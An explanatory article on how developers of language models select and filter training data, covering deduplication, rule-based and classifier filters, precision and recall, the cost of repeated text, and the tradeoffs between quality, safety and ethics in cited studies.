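# How and why AI developers select training data: quality, safety and ethics

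## What training data does to a model, and where developers can choose

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Training changes them little by little until the model's predictions fit the text developers supply. The model picks up both facts about chemistry and habits of politeness from this training data, rather than from programmers writing them in by hand. The data includes web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers and, increasingly, text written by other models. The companies and research groups that develop language models rarely use this material raw. They delete some of it, show the model some of it more often than the rest, rewrite some, and produce new text of their own. Those decisions affect what the model can do, how it behaves, and the people who wrote the text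 or appear in it.

### How a model learns from tokens

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. During training, the model reads a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then computes the loss, a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6; at a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. The software calculates which way to shift each parameter to lower the loss, and shifts them all slightly. It does this for a large batch of tokens at once, then moves on to the next batch.

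The training loss doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, or kind ones from cruel ones. Each token makes the model more likely to produce text like its source, and text that occurs often has more influence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, treats every document as a small dataset in which each token is a label for the words before it. On this view, a page containing "2+2=5" has one wrong label among many right ones. The K2 developers therefore kept machine-written mathematics without checking the answers, because a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. They removed only texts with defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops. This reasoning works for scattered errors, but if thousands of pages repeat the same error, the model will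 probably learn it.

### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Training runs in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. Pretraining is the first and longest. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages, which gave it most of its knowledge and its general command of language. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not yet behave like an assistant.

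Midtraining still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a narrower selection of text. For the K2 model it took about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, worked reasoning, code, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Between the first and last of its four midtraining steps, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely moved, from 89.1 to 89.5, while its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 70.7 to 84.9. The term "midtraining" has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training.

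Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers or on pairs of answers with the better one marked. They may also set it tasks and reward it when a program finds that it succeeded. Pretraining uses so much text, as Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, that developers mostly choose whole sources or topics, whereas post-training datasets are often small enough for them to choose individual examples.

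### Why early choices are costly to revise

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline for developing an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training and testing the assistant took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a stated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining took more than 44 of those days, midtraining a day and a half, an extra stage for long documents about one day, and post-training about nine days. A developer can therefore redo midtraining within a week, but changing the pretraining corpus means repeating about six weeks of pretraining and then every later stage on the new base model.

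Developers settle the main pretraining choices beforehand by running trials on small models, but these trials can mislead. When the K2 developers compared three blends of data, the blend that did best in models of 1.5 billion parameters was the one they predicted would do worst at 32 billion.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a later stage of training could make up for an earlier choice of data, using models of 3 billion parameters. The researchers added short first-person comments, written by another model to express a fixed list of values, to about a tenth of the training documents. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end, and both then had the same post-training. The early version followed the list of values better. Its advantage in avoiding risky choices in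 moral dilemmas was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a smaller pair of models. The late version did as well or better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

Introducing safety data earlier in pretraining does not always make a model safer, however. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added reworked versions of harmful text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were often the safest. Early gains also may not last. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that further training on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition tested, including in models that had started from filtered data. The language experiments used small models, so they support only the modest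 claim that some traits are hard to add at the end of training, and that developers still have to check after every later stage whether the traits learned early remain.

### Five things a developer can do with data

The simplest way to change training data is to remove documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model without text about biological threats. A word filter kept every document that contained no more than two terms from a list of suspect words, which was over 90% of the corpus. A small model then scored the rest for risk and discarded the documents that scored too high. This second step used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the main model.

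Developers also deduplicate, which means deleting exact or near copies. Web datasets overlap heavily because many derive from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open-source project Marin pooled 152 datasets and removed 2.33 billion of 18.71 billion documents as copies. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), deduplication removed 11.6% of the tokens. The team removed another 0.4% through decontamination, which meant deleting documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. Training on those documents could inflate the model's test scores.

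Weighting changes how often a model trains on a document while keeping it in the corpus, though a weight of zero is equivalent to removing it. If encyclopedia articles make up 1% of a corpus and a developer draws 5% of the training tokens from them, the model trains on each article five times as often as it would without weighting. Marin sorts its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality and sets a weight for each group.

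A developer can rewrite a document to keep its facts but drop its tone or instructions. Sam and colleagues used data in which a model had rewritten harmful passages to keep the factual knowledge and explain why acting on it would be dangerous.

Finally, developers add synthetic text. The K2 developers appended questions to web pages, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs in the page, and used a program to compute the answers. These questions were a small part of the about 10 trillion pretraining tokens that came from synthetic sources.

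### Classifiers, thresholds, precision and recall

People can't read billions of documents, so most of these operations depend on automatic judgements. Sometimes a fixed rule is enough, such as keeping only pages of 50 to 100,000 words. For subtler properties, developers use a classifier, a program that scores each document. People or a large model label a sample of documents, and developers train a smaller model to reproduce those labels and score the rest. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) took 500,000 such labels for mathematical and medical text from a model with 70 billion parameters.

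To filter documents by score, the developer has to pick a threshold for each score, then remove documents above the harmfulness threshold or below the quality threshold. The filter's precision is the share of removed documents that deserved removal, and its recall is the share of documents deserving removal that it removed.

Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 950 harmful documents, leaves 50, and also removes 9,990 harmless ones. Its recall is 95%, but its precision, the share of removed documents that were harmful, is 950 out of 10,940, or about 8.7%. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful documents in the corpus, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless documents wrongly flagged, precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Precision is low here mainly because harmful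 documents are rare. If 50,000 of the million documents were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 83%.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The first and last rows below use invented but plausible rates for the same corpus.

| Score needed for removal | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Precision | Recall | Harmful left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (only clear cases go) | 700 | 999 | 41% | 70% | 300 |
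| As in the example | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 95% | 50 |
| Low (slight suspicion is enough) | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 99% | 10 |

Going from the middle row to the last removes 40 more harmful documents and 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 harmless documents for each harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which harmless documents are removed. A developer with text to spare can easily do without a random 5% of a corpus, but the harmless documents removed by mistake are seldom a random sample.

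Minder and colleagues used a classifier to rate documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-rate 975 of the documents the classifier had placed at level 5. Opus confirmed 2.7% as severe, judged 61% benign and placed the rest in between, so 2.7% is the classifier's precision by the strictest standard. The wrongly flagged documents were typically safety data sheets, source code, spam and records of who owns a web domain. Because the audit covered only flagged documents, it could not show how much the classifier had missed. The team accepted the low precision because their main experiment only added a comment to each flagged document. If they had deleted flagged documents instead, they would have lost harmless material such as the safety data sheets.

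*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained on 10 trillion tokens and then on 1 trillion from the same corpus, which its developers had filtered again at a much higher quality-score threshold. But filtering by quality score can also be too strict. When the researchers on domain-specific pretraining kept only their highest-scoring documents, the results were poor, and they suspect that the selection had become too uniform. A threshold of 2.5 worked best on a range from 2 to 5.

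Precision and recall also depend on the unit that a filter removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured medical content token by token. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and in documents that a classifier had marked as medical, only half the tokens were medical. A filter that works on whole documents must therefore either discard a good deal of unrelated text or let scattered medical passages through. Precision and recall also depend on who or what labelled the data. *No Safe Dose* notes that a set of images with "0%" unsafe content is at 0% only by the standard of the labeller that built it.

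### Quality, safety and ethics

Developers make these choices for reasons of quality, safety and ethics. Quality is about whether the data makes the model more capable. Xu and colleagues argue that this never depends on the text alone, because the same document can help one model and do nothing for another that has already learned its contents. Safety is about whether the data makes the model less dangerous or better behaved. This also has to be judged from the trained model, and the results can be surprising. Among the base models of Sam and colleagues, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary text generation. Ethics is about whether it is right to use the data and who is affected. Test scores can't settle this, since a model may gain a great deal from a diary whose author never agreed to its use.

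A single data-processing step can serve several purposes. Deduplication avoids training on repeated text, and it also makes a model less likely to memorise and recite a passage, which matters if the passage contains someone's address. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of copies, sexual content and personal data together as safety measures, although removing personal data is at least as much an ethical obligation to the people concerned.

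Quality, safety and ethics can also conflict over a single document. An openly licensed textbook chapter on growing dangerous bacteria is good teaching material and free to use, but a developer may still want to exclude it. A novel from a pirate site may be well written and harmless, but its author has reason to object. A quality classifier may give a post in a regional dialect a low score, but removing such posts makes the model worse for people who speak that dialect. Marin has a version of this problem with the computer code in its training data. One of its sources, Stack v3, removes files at programmers' request, however useful the code may be, so each new download can be slightly smaller than the last. Held accepts that nobody will be able to rebuild the dataset exactly.

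## What "quality" means and how it is measured

Developers use the word "quality" for at least four properties of a text. The text may be well formed, meaning that it consists of coherent sentences rather than menus, error messages or strings of search keywords. It may resemble a collection the developer already trusts, such as Wikipedia. A student may be able to learn from it. Finally, a model trained on it may score better than the same model trained on something else.

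Developers mostly want data that benefits the model, and Xu and colleagues use "quality" in this sense. Measuring that benefit takes a training run, which is impractical for each of several billion documents. Developers therefore judge single documents by form, resemblance or educational value, hoping that these predict benefit, but they don't always. Xu and colleagues describe QuRating, a method in which a language model compares documents on properties such as writing style and expertise. Models trained on documents selected for writing style predicted text best, but they did little better on tests than models trained on a random selection.

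### Rules for well-formed text

Common Crawl yields about 20 terabytes of text a month, and most of it isn't natural language. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), researchers at Google used a short list of rules to turn the April 2019 crawl into C4, a corpus of about 750 gigabytes. They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. They discarded any page that had fewer than five sentences or contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose. They also discarded pages with any word from a list of obscene terms, which is a judgement about offensiveness rather than form.

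*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, added rules based on simple statistics. A page has to contain at least two of eight very common words (*the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have*, *with*), a rule that removes lists of product names but keeps almost any English paragraph. Words must average between 3 and 10 characters, and no more than 30% of lines may end in an ellipsis. Pages are also removed for repetition if more than 30% of their lines are duplicates, or if their most frequent two-word phrase accounts for more than 20% of their characters. When the team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on small samples, these rules greatly improved the models' predictions on three test sets. The team had also considered ranking pages by how well an existing model predicts them, but repetitive text is easy to predict, so a high rank wouldn't mean high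 quality.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) tested such filtering rules one at a time while building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. For each version of the data, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens and averaged their scores. C4's rule about punctuation at the end of lines gave the largest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. C4's other rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7%, so the team kept those and looked for a milder punctuation rule.

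To find filtering rules, the FineWeb team measured more than 50 statistics on a good and a bad version of the same crawl, picked 16 cut-offs that separated the two, and trained models to test each. The three they adopted drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if duplicated lines hold at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. They describe the form of a page, but the team chose them and their limits by measuring the benefit to trained models. The limits suit English, and *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the method to other languages, sets new ones for each.

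### Removing copies and test questions

Rules of this kind apply to one page at a time, so they can't detect duplicate pages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4. Removing copies shrank the datasets they studied by up to 19%, and models trained on the smaller versions predicted text as well as or better than models trained on the originals. Many copies are inexact, such as two flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and months.

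The usual method for finding near copies is MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in 1997. FineWeb's version works like this:

1. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words. A 200-word page has 196 of them if none repeats.
2. The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. If someone changes one word in the middle of the page, five runs change. The two versions share 191 of 201 runs, so *s* is 0.95.
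3. Computing *s* for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. Instead, a hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and the program records only the smallest number for each document. Every run in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two records agree exactly when that run occurs in both. They therefore agree with probability *s*.
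4. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions and splits the results into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as copies if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.
5. If A matches C and B matches C, all three form a cluster. The program keeps one of them at random and deletes the rest.

The formula gives a match probability of about 5% for documents with a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. The method almost always catches a page with one changed word. But ten changed words scattered through a 200-word page lower *s* to 0.59 and the probability of a match to about 19%, so the method often misses short pages made from a template.

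Removing more duplicates doesn't always improve training data. Penedo and colleagues first removed copies across all 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, starting with the newest. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots, but a model trained on the result hardly improved. They then took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the part they had kept and another on the part they had removed, after deleting the copies within it. The kept part was worse training data, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A page from 2013 was kept only if no later crawl contained a copy, and such pages were apparently often junk. The researchers then removed copies only within each snapshot, which worked better, and used the low-quality data kept from 2013 as the "bad" version when they chose the three rules above.

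The number of copies of a document is weak evidence of quality on its own. Ettinger and colleagues agree, and they removed as many copies as they could from their web data so that they could decide afterwards which documents to repeat. *FineWeb2* records how many copies each document had and repeats some documents. How many times it repeats a document depends on how often documents with the same number of copies pass the other filters.

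Decontamination uses similar tools. The Gopher team removed any training document whose similarity to a test document exceeded 0.8, measured on runs of 13 words. According to Lee and colleagues, GPT-3's developers counted any shared run of 13 words as a match, which flagged up to 90% of their test tasks as potentially contaminated. Neither rule detects paraphrased test questions.

### Classifiers for resemblance and educational value

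A well-formed page can still be worthless, so developers use classifiers to make finer judgements. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared many of them, changing only the data and keeping the model, training recipe and number of tokens the same. The project and its dataset are known as DCLM.

fastText, a simple and fast program, performed best. It looks up a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages the lists and turns the result into a probability. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half, the reference set, combined instructions and model-written answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset with popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain words. A page's score is the probability that it belongs to the reference set, and DCLM keeps the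 top-scoring 10% of pages.

The team's main measure averages 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Without a classifier to select the data, models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens scored 27.5. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised the score to 28.6, and using fastText raised it to 30.2. Selecting pages by how likely other pages were to link to them gave only 26.1. The choice of reference also made a large difference. With 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, models scored 41.0 when the reference was instructions and explanations, 37.5 when it was a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and 35.7 when it was Wikipedia alone. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 38.7. The team could not repeat enough runs to measure random variation well, so the smaller differences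 may be due to chance.

In a longer run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. To check for contamination, the team deleted passages that matched MMLU questions and answers and retrained a model. Its score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so copied questions probably don't explain the gains. The team also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing good training data.

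Penedo and colleagues selected pages for their second dataset, FineWeb-Edu, by educational value. They asked Llama 3 70B to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. A page earned a first point for some basic information on an educational topic and a third for introducing ideas from a school curriculum coherently. A page that read like a textbook chapter could earn four points. The prompt specified the level of younger pupils because the model might otherwise have favoured research abstracts. The researchers then trained a small classifier on those grades and used it to grade all of FineWeb. With Llama's grades treated as correct, the classifier scored 82% on a measure that combines precision and recall for the pages it kept.

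FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages graded 3 or higher, which contain 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. The team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Selecting for educational value raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a test of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Li and colleagues compared DCLM with FineWeb-Edu by training 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens. DCLM reached 50.8% on MMLU and FineWeb-Edu 37.3%. But the two datasets also differ in how their makers extracted text and removed duplicates, so the result doesn't prove that resemblance is a better criterion than educational value.

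The methods can give very different results for the same page, as an invented example shows. A home baker posts a 400-word, 30-line page titled "Why did my dough stop rising?" Twelve lines are full sentences or paragraphs explaining that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide and slows down in a cold kitchen. The other 18 are menu entries and ingredients such as "500 g flour". Another site has copied the page and replaced the last 30 words with its own footer.

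| Method | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C4 rules | Keep 12 lines and drop the ingredients | Only lines with end punctuation stay |
| Gopher rules | Keep the whole page | Length, common words and repetition are within the limits |
| FineWeb's three rules | Keep the whole page, narrowly | 60% of lines are short, and the limit is 67% |
| MinHash | Delete one of the two copies | A similarity of 0.86 gives a 99% chance of a match |
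| DCLM classifier | High score, probably keep | A question with a plain explanation resembles the Reddit posts |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Grade 2, discard | Some science, but mixed up with a recipe |
| Benefit to the model | Unknown | One page changes a model too little to measure |

Open corpora of 2025 and 2026 combine these methods, but they increasingly use the classifier's score to rank pages rather than to accept or reject them. For Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules removed 84.6% of them, and deduplication cut the remainder to 9.7 billion. They sorted these into 24 topics and used a fastText classifier's scores to divide each topic into twenty tiers. The classifier's reference set was DCLM's plus two collections of chatbot conversations. They could then repeat documents from the upper tiers and thin out the lower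 ones.

*Beam Model Technical Report* follows the same scheme and notes that the classifier must then rank pages reliably across the whole range, not just around one cut-off. It uses DCLM's fastText classifier as the baseline. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), another refined version of Common Crawl, came with open-source classifiers and recipes that other developers can apply to their own data. *MiniCPM4* (2025) chose the classifier's reference texts by measuring how much they improved a model, on the hypothesis that texts which improve a model also make good examples for a classifier. It used fastText because scoring pages with a language model takes much more compute.

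### What a quality score measures

Filtering more strictly by a classifier's score can make training data worse even when enough text remains, which suggests that the score doesn't track quality in general. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested stricter filtering with a fastText classifier whose reference was OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. Gao built six training sets that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and kept each at 40 gigabytes so that a shortage of text couldn't explain the results. The average performance of models with 1.3 billion parameters across 13 tasks first improved as the filter tightened and then got worse.

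Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In an ordinary sample of pages, high scores go along with good writing, but when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring pages, the selection fills up with pages that share surface features with the reference. Gao tested this by using other classifiers to measure how much of each training set resembled books or medical abstracts. A filter that tracked general quality should have increased both shares as it removed junk. Instead, the book-like share stayed level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents and then fell sharply, and the share resembling abstracts began to fall even earlier. Apparently the filter was discarding good prose that didn't look like pages linked from Reddit.

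Gao tested one classifier, and several of the tasks were too hard for the models to show a trend. The decline doesn't always start so early, since DCLM got its best results by discarding 90% of the pages that had already passed rule-based filters. How strict a filter should be also depends on how much compute and data a developer has.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered ever more strictly, using several different references. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions. But except when the ARC questions were the reference, the models got better at predicting the reference only up to a point, and then got worse. With two of the references, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.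 If the classifier worked by finding web pages that resemble the reference, stricter filtering should have made the models better at predicting it.

This is because an ideal classifier gives a document the score *R* / (*R* + *W*), where *R* is the document's probability in the reference and *W* is its probability on the ordinary web. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose that news reports make up 10% of both the reference and the web, while worked answers to science questions make up 1% of the reference and 0.01% of the web. News reports then score 0.5 and science answers score 0.99, although the reference contains ten times as many news reports as science answers. A strict filter keeps the science answers and drops the news, and a model trained on the result will predict most of the reference badly.

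Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by splitting one reference into ten parts by score. As the filter tightened, the models' loss on the top tenth fell steadily, while their loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. They also tried a method that selects web pages to reproduce the whole reference. Models trained this way predicted the reference better, but they were less accurate on the test when the reference was a general collection of instructions.

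The classifier measures how much more a page resembles the reference text than ordinary web text. Filtering by this measure helps partly because much ordinary web text is poor, so pages unlike it tend to be better. It also helps because the popular references consist largely of questions, answers and explanations, as do the tests. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that classifier filtering is best seen as a way to align training data with tests.

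The score also reflects features that have little to do with either. One of their references contained shorter texts than the web at large, and the classifier learned to score short pages higher. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has a similar weakness. According to Xu and colleagues, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the classifier's decision for about 7% of them.

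Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test for a more general kind of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean one should do better even at predicting the dirty one, because it learns more from the same number of tokens. This prediction mostly held when the researchers made text dirty by shuffling the words of some documents. It did not hold when a quality classifier ranked the pages. A model trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better than a model trained on that 5%, possibly because the middling pages were more varied.

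Defenders of classifiers can accept all this and still recommend them, on the grounds that filters are meant to produce better models and imitating the reference is only a means to that. Nait Saada and colleagues partly agree. They think filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad data at scale, and they consider a small, excellent collection more useful for training a classifier than for training a model, because it lacks variety. Li and colleagues have evidence that points the same way. Mixing Wikipedia, books and other trusted sources into C4 raised its score by 2.2 points, but mixing them into DCLM's filtered pages lowered the score by 1.2 points.

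Nait Saada and colleagues also report that training on filtered data gave higher accuracy than training on its reference data (53.8% against 50.1%). That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because this reference was the top 20% of web pages from an earlier round of filtering, not a hand-picked collection.

However, this defence depends on how good the tests are. Penedo and colleagues judged their data by academic benchmarks, and they acknowledge that an evaluation closer to how people use language models might be more reliable. Their educational filter favoured pages about teaching and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel. The FineWeb-Edu model was better than the model trained on plain FineWeb at predicting scientific papers and mathematics, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and ordinary web pages. The filter may therefore be less useful than the MMLU scores suggest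 for someone who wants to chat about a film or plan a trip.

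## When filtering helps and when it wastes data

DCLM's strict filters keep about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its copy of Common Crawl, or roughly 2%. The argument for filtering this strictly has three premises: compute limits the number of tokens a developer can train on, a model learns less per token from poor text than from good text, and enough good text remains after filtering to fill the training run. If all three are true, every poor document in the run takes the place of a better one, so removing it has no downside.

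### When good text runs out

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more tokens. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, implies that model size and the number of tokens should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

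In the DCLM comparisons, every model trained on the same number of tokens, so compute was the limit and filtering clearly helped. Filtered text can run short for a model with a trillion parameters, which needs about 20 trillion tokens by the Chinchilla ratio. DCLM's filtered corpus has less than a fifth of that. Many developers train on far more tokens than the ratio suggests, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Once the good text runs out, developers can repeat it, loosen the filter, or have a model rewrite some of the text they would otherwise discard.

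### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the cost of repetition. They trained more than 400 models on parts of C4, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. An epoch is one full pass through the data. They then fitted a formula for *D′*, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect as the repeated text:

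*D′* = *U* + *kU*(1 − e^(−*R*/*k*))

Here *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *k* is a constant estimated at about 15. The formula assumes that a token loses about 1/*k* of its remaining value with each repetition.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens. Four epochs (*R* = 3) process 400 billion tokens, which are worth 372 billion new ones (93%). Sixteen epochs process 1,600 billion, which are worth about 1,050 billion new ones. The fortieth epoch adds the equivalent of only 8 billion new tokens, and no number of epochs can bring the total above the equivalent of 1,600 billion new tokens.

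The formula matches the measurements for small numbers of epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens. With many epochs, the formula underestimates the loss. In models trained for 44 epochs, the loss rose partway through training, which the formula doesn't allow for. Repeating a small part of the corpus many times can also do more harm than repeating all of it a few times. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

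When text is scarce, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend repeating it, adding computer code, and filtering only noisy datasets. In their tests, Python code could replace up to half of the text without lowering scores on language tasks. Filtering helped when they kept only the quarter of C4 that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best and repeated it almost twice, but not when they removed overlapping passages and repeated the rest four times. C4 had already passed through rule-based filters, so these experiments tested a second round of filtering, not the filtering of raw web pages.

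### Why the best threshold depends on compute

The formula also shows how a filter can help in a short training run and hurt in a long one. In an invented example, an unfiltered corpus has 1,000 billion tokens, a filter keeps the best 100 billion, and an average unfiltered token is worth half as much as a filtered one. The table gives the worth of each run in billions of fresh, filtered tokens.

| Tokens processed (billions) | Epochs, filtered | Worth, filtered | Epochs, unfiltered | Worth, unfiltered |
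|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 777 | 1 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1,177 | 2 | 984 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 1,489 | 4 | 1,860 |

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found a similar reversal in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. From 128 million image-caption pairs collected from the web, a filter modelled on the one behind the public LAION dataset kept the 10% whose captions best matched their images. When training processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered data produced the better model. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

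The researchers also varied the threshold. In a run of 32 million pairs, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst, but in a run of 640 million the order reversed. A developer who chooses a threshold in short trials will therefore tend to make it too strict for the final run.

A full training run at every threshold would take too much compute, so Goyal and colleagues predict the results instead. They write a model's error after *n* samples as *an*^*b* + *d*, where *b* is negative and is further below zero for more useful data. They assume that *b* halves after every *τ* repetitions. They estimate *b* and *τ* separately for each quality tier, then use these estimates to predict the error for a combination of tiers without training on it.

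The figure of 35 repetitions probably doesn't apply to language models. CLIP learns by comparing pairs with each other, so doubling the data quadruples the possible comparisons. The researchers also note that the reversal might come much later with a larger pool.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that strict filtering still helps language models when the filtered data is repeated for ten epochs. They compared ten epochs of DCLM's filtered pages with one epoch of DCLM's version of RefinedWeb, a web corpus ten times as large that included all the DCLM pages but was filtered without a quality classifier. The ten epochs produced better models at several levels of compute, provided the team raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so limits the damage from repetition. For a model with 12.6 billion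 parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling the weight decay raised the score after ten epochs from 48.9 to 52.3. One epoch of fresh DCLM text gave 55.0, so repetition still lowered the score.

Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when data is much scarcer than compute, so that a couple of passes over the looser corpus would probably beat many passes over the strict one. They also found a middle course for when good text is limited, repeating the best documents and dropping the weakest. The quality tiers of Dolma 3 also allow this.

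### Training without a filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which data gives the best model when compute isn't a constraint. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods that use more compute eventually overtake methods built on human judgement.

The researchers couldn't train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from it. They applied five filters to the smallest pool.

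| Data | What the filter requires | Share kept | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | Nothing | 100% | 670 |
| Stop words | At least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 |
| Repetition | Few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 |
| English | A high score from a language classifier | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 |
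| DCLM | RefinedWeb's rules, no copies, and a high quality score | 2.1% | 14 |

The study's models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, the team varied the model size, training length and weight decay to find the lowest loss they could reach. They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written text. All three are cleaner than Common Crawl, so the choice of test text should, if anything, have favoured filtering.

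The unfiltered pool produced the worst models when compute was low and the best when compute was highest. The 15-million-parameter model never did as well on the pool as on the four looser selections, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the pool than on any of the five filtered selections. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool had the lowest loss, 3.37. Results on three easy question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

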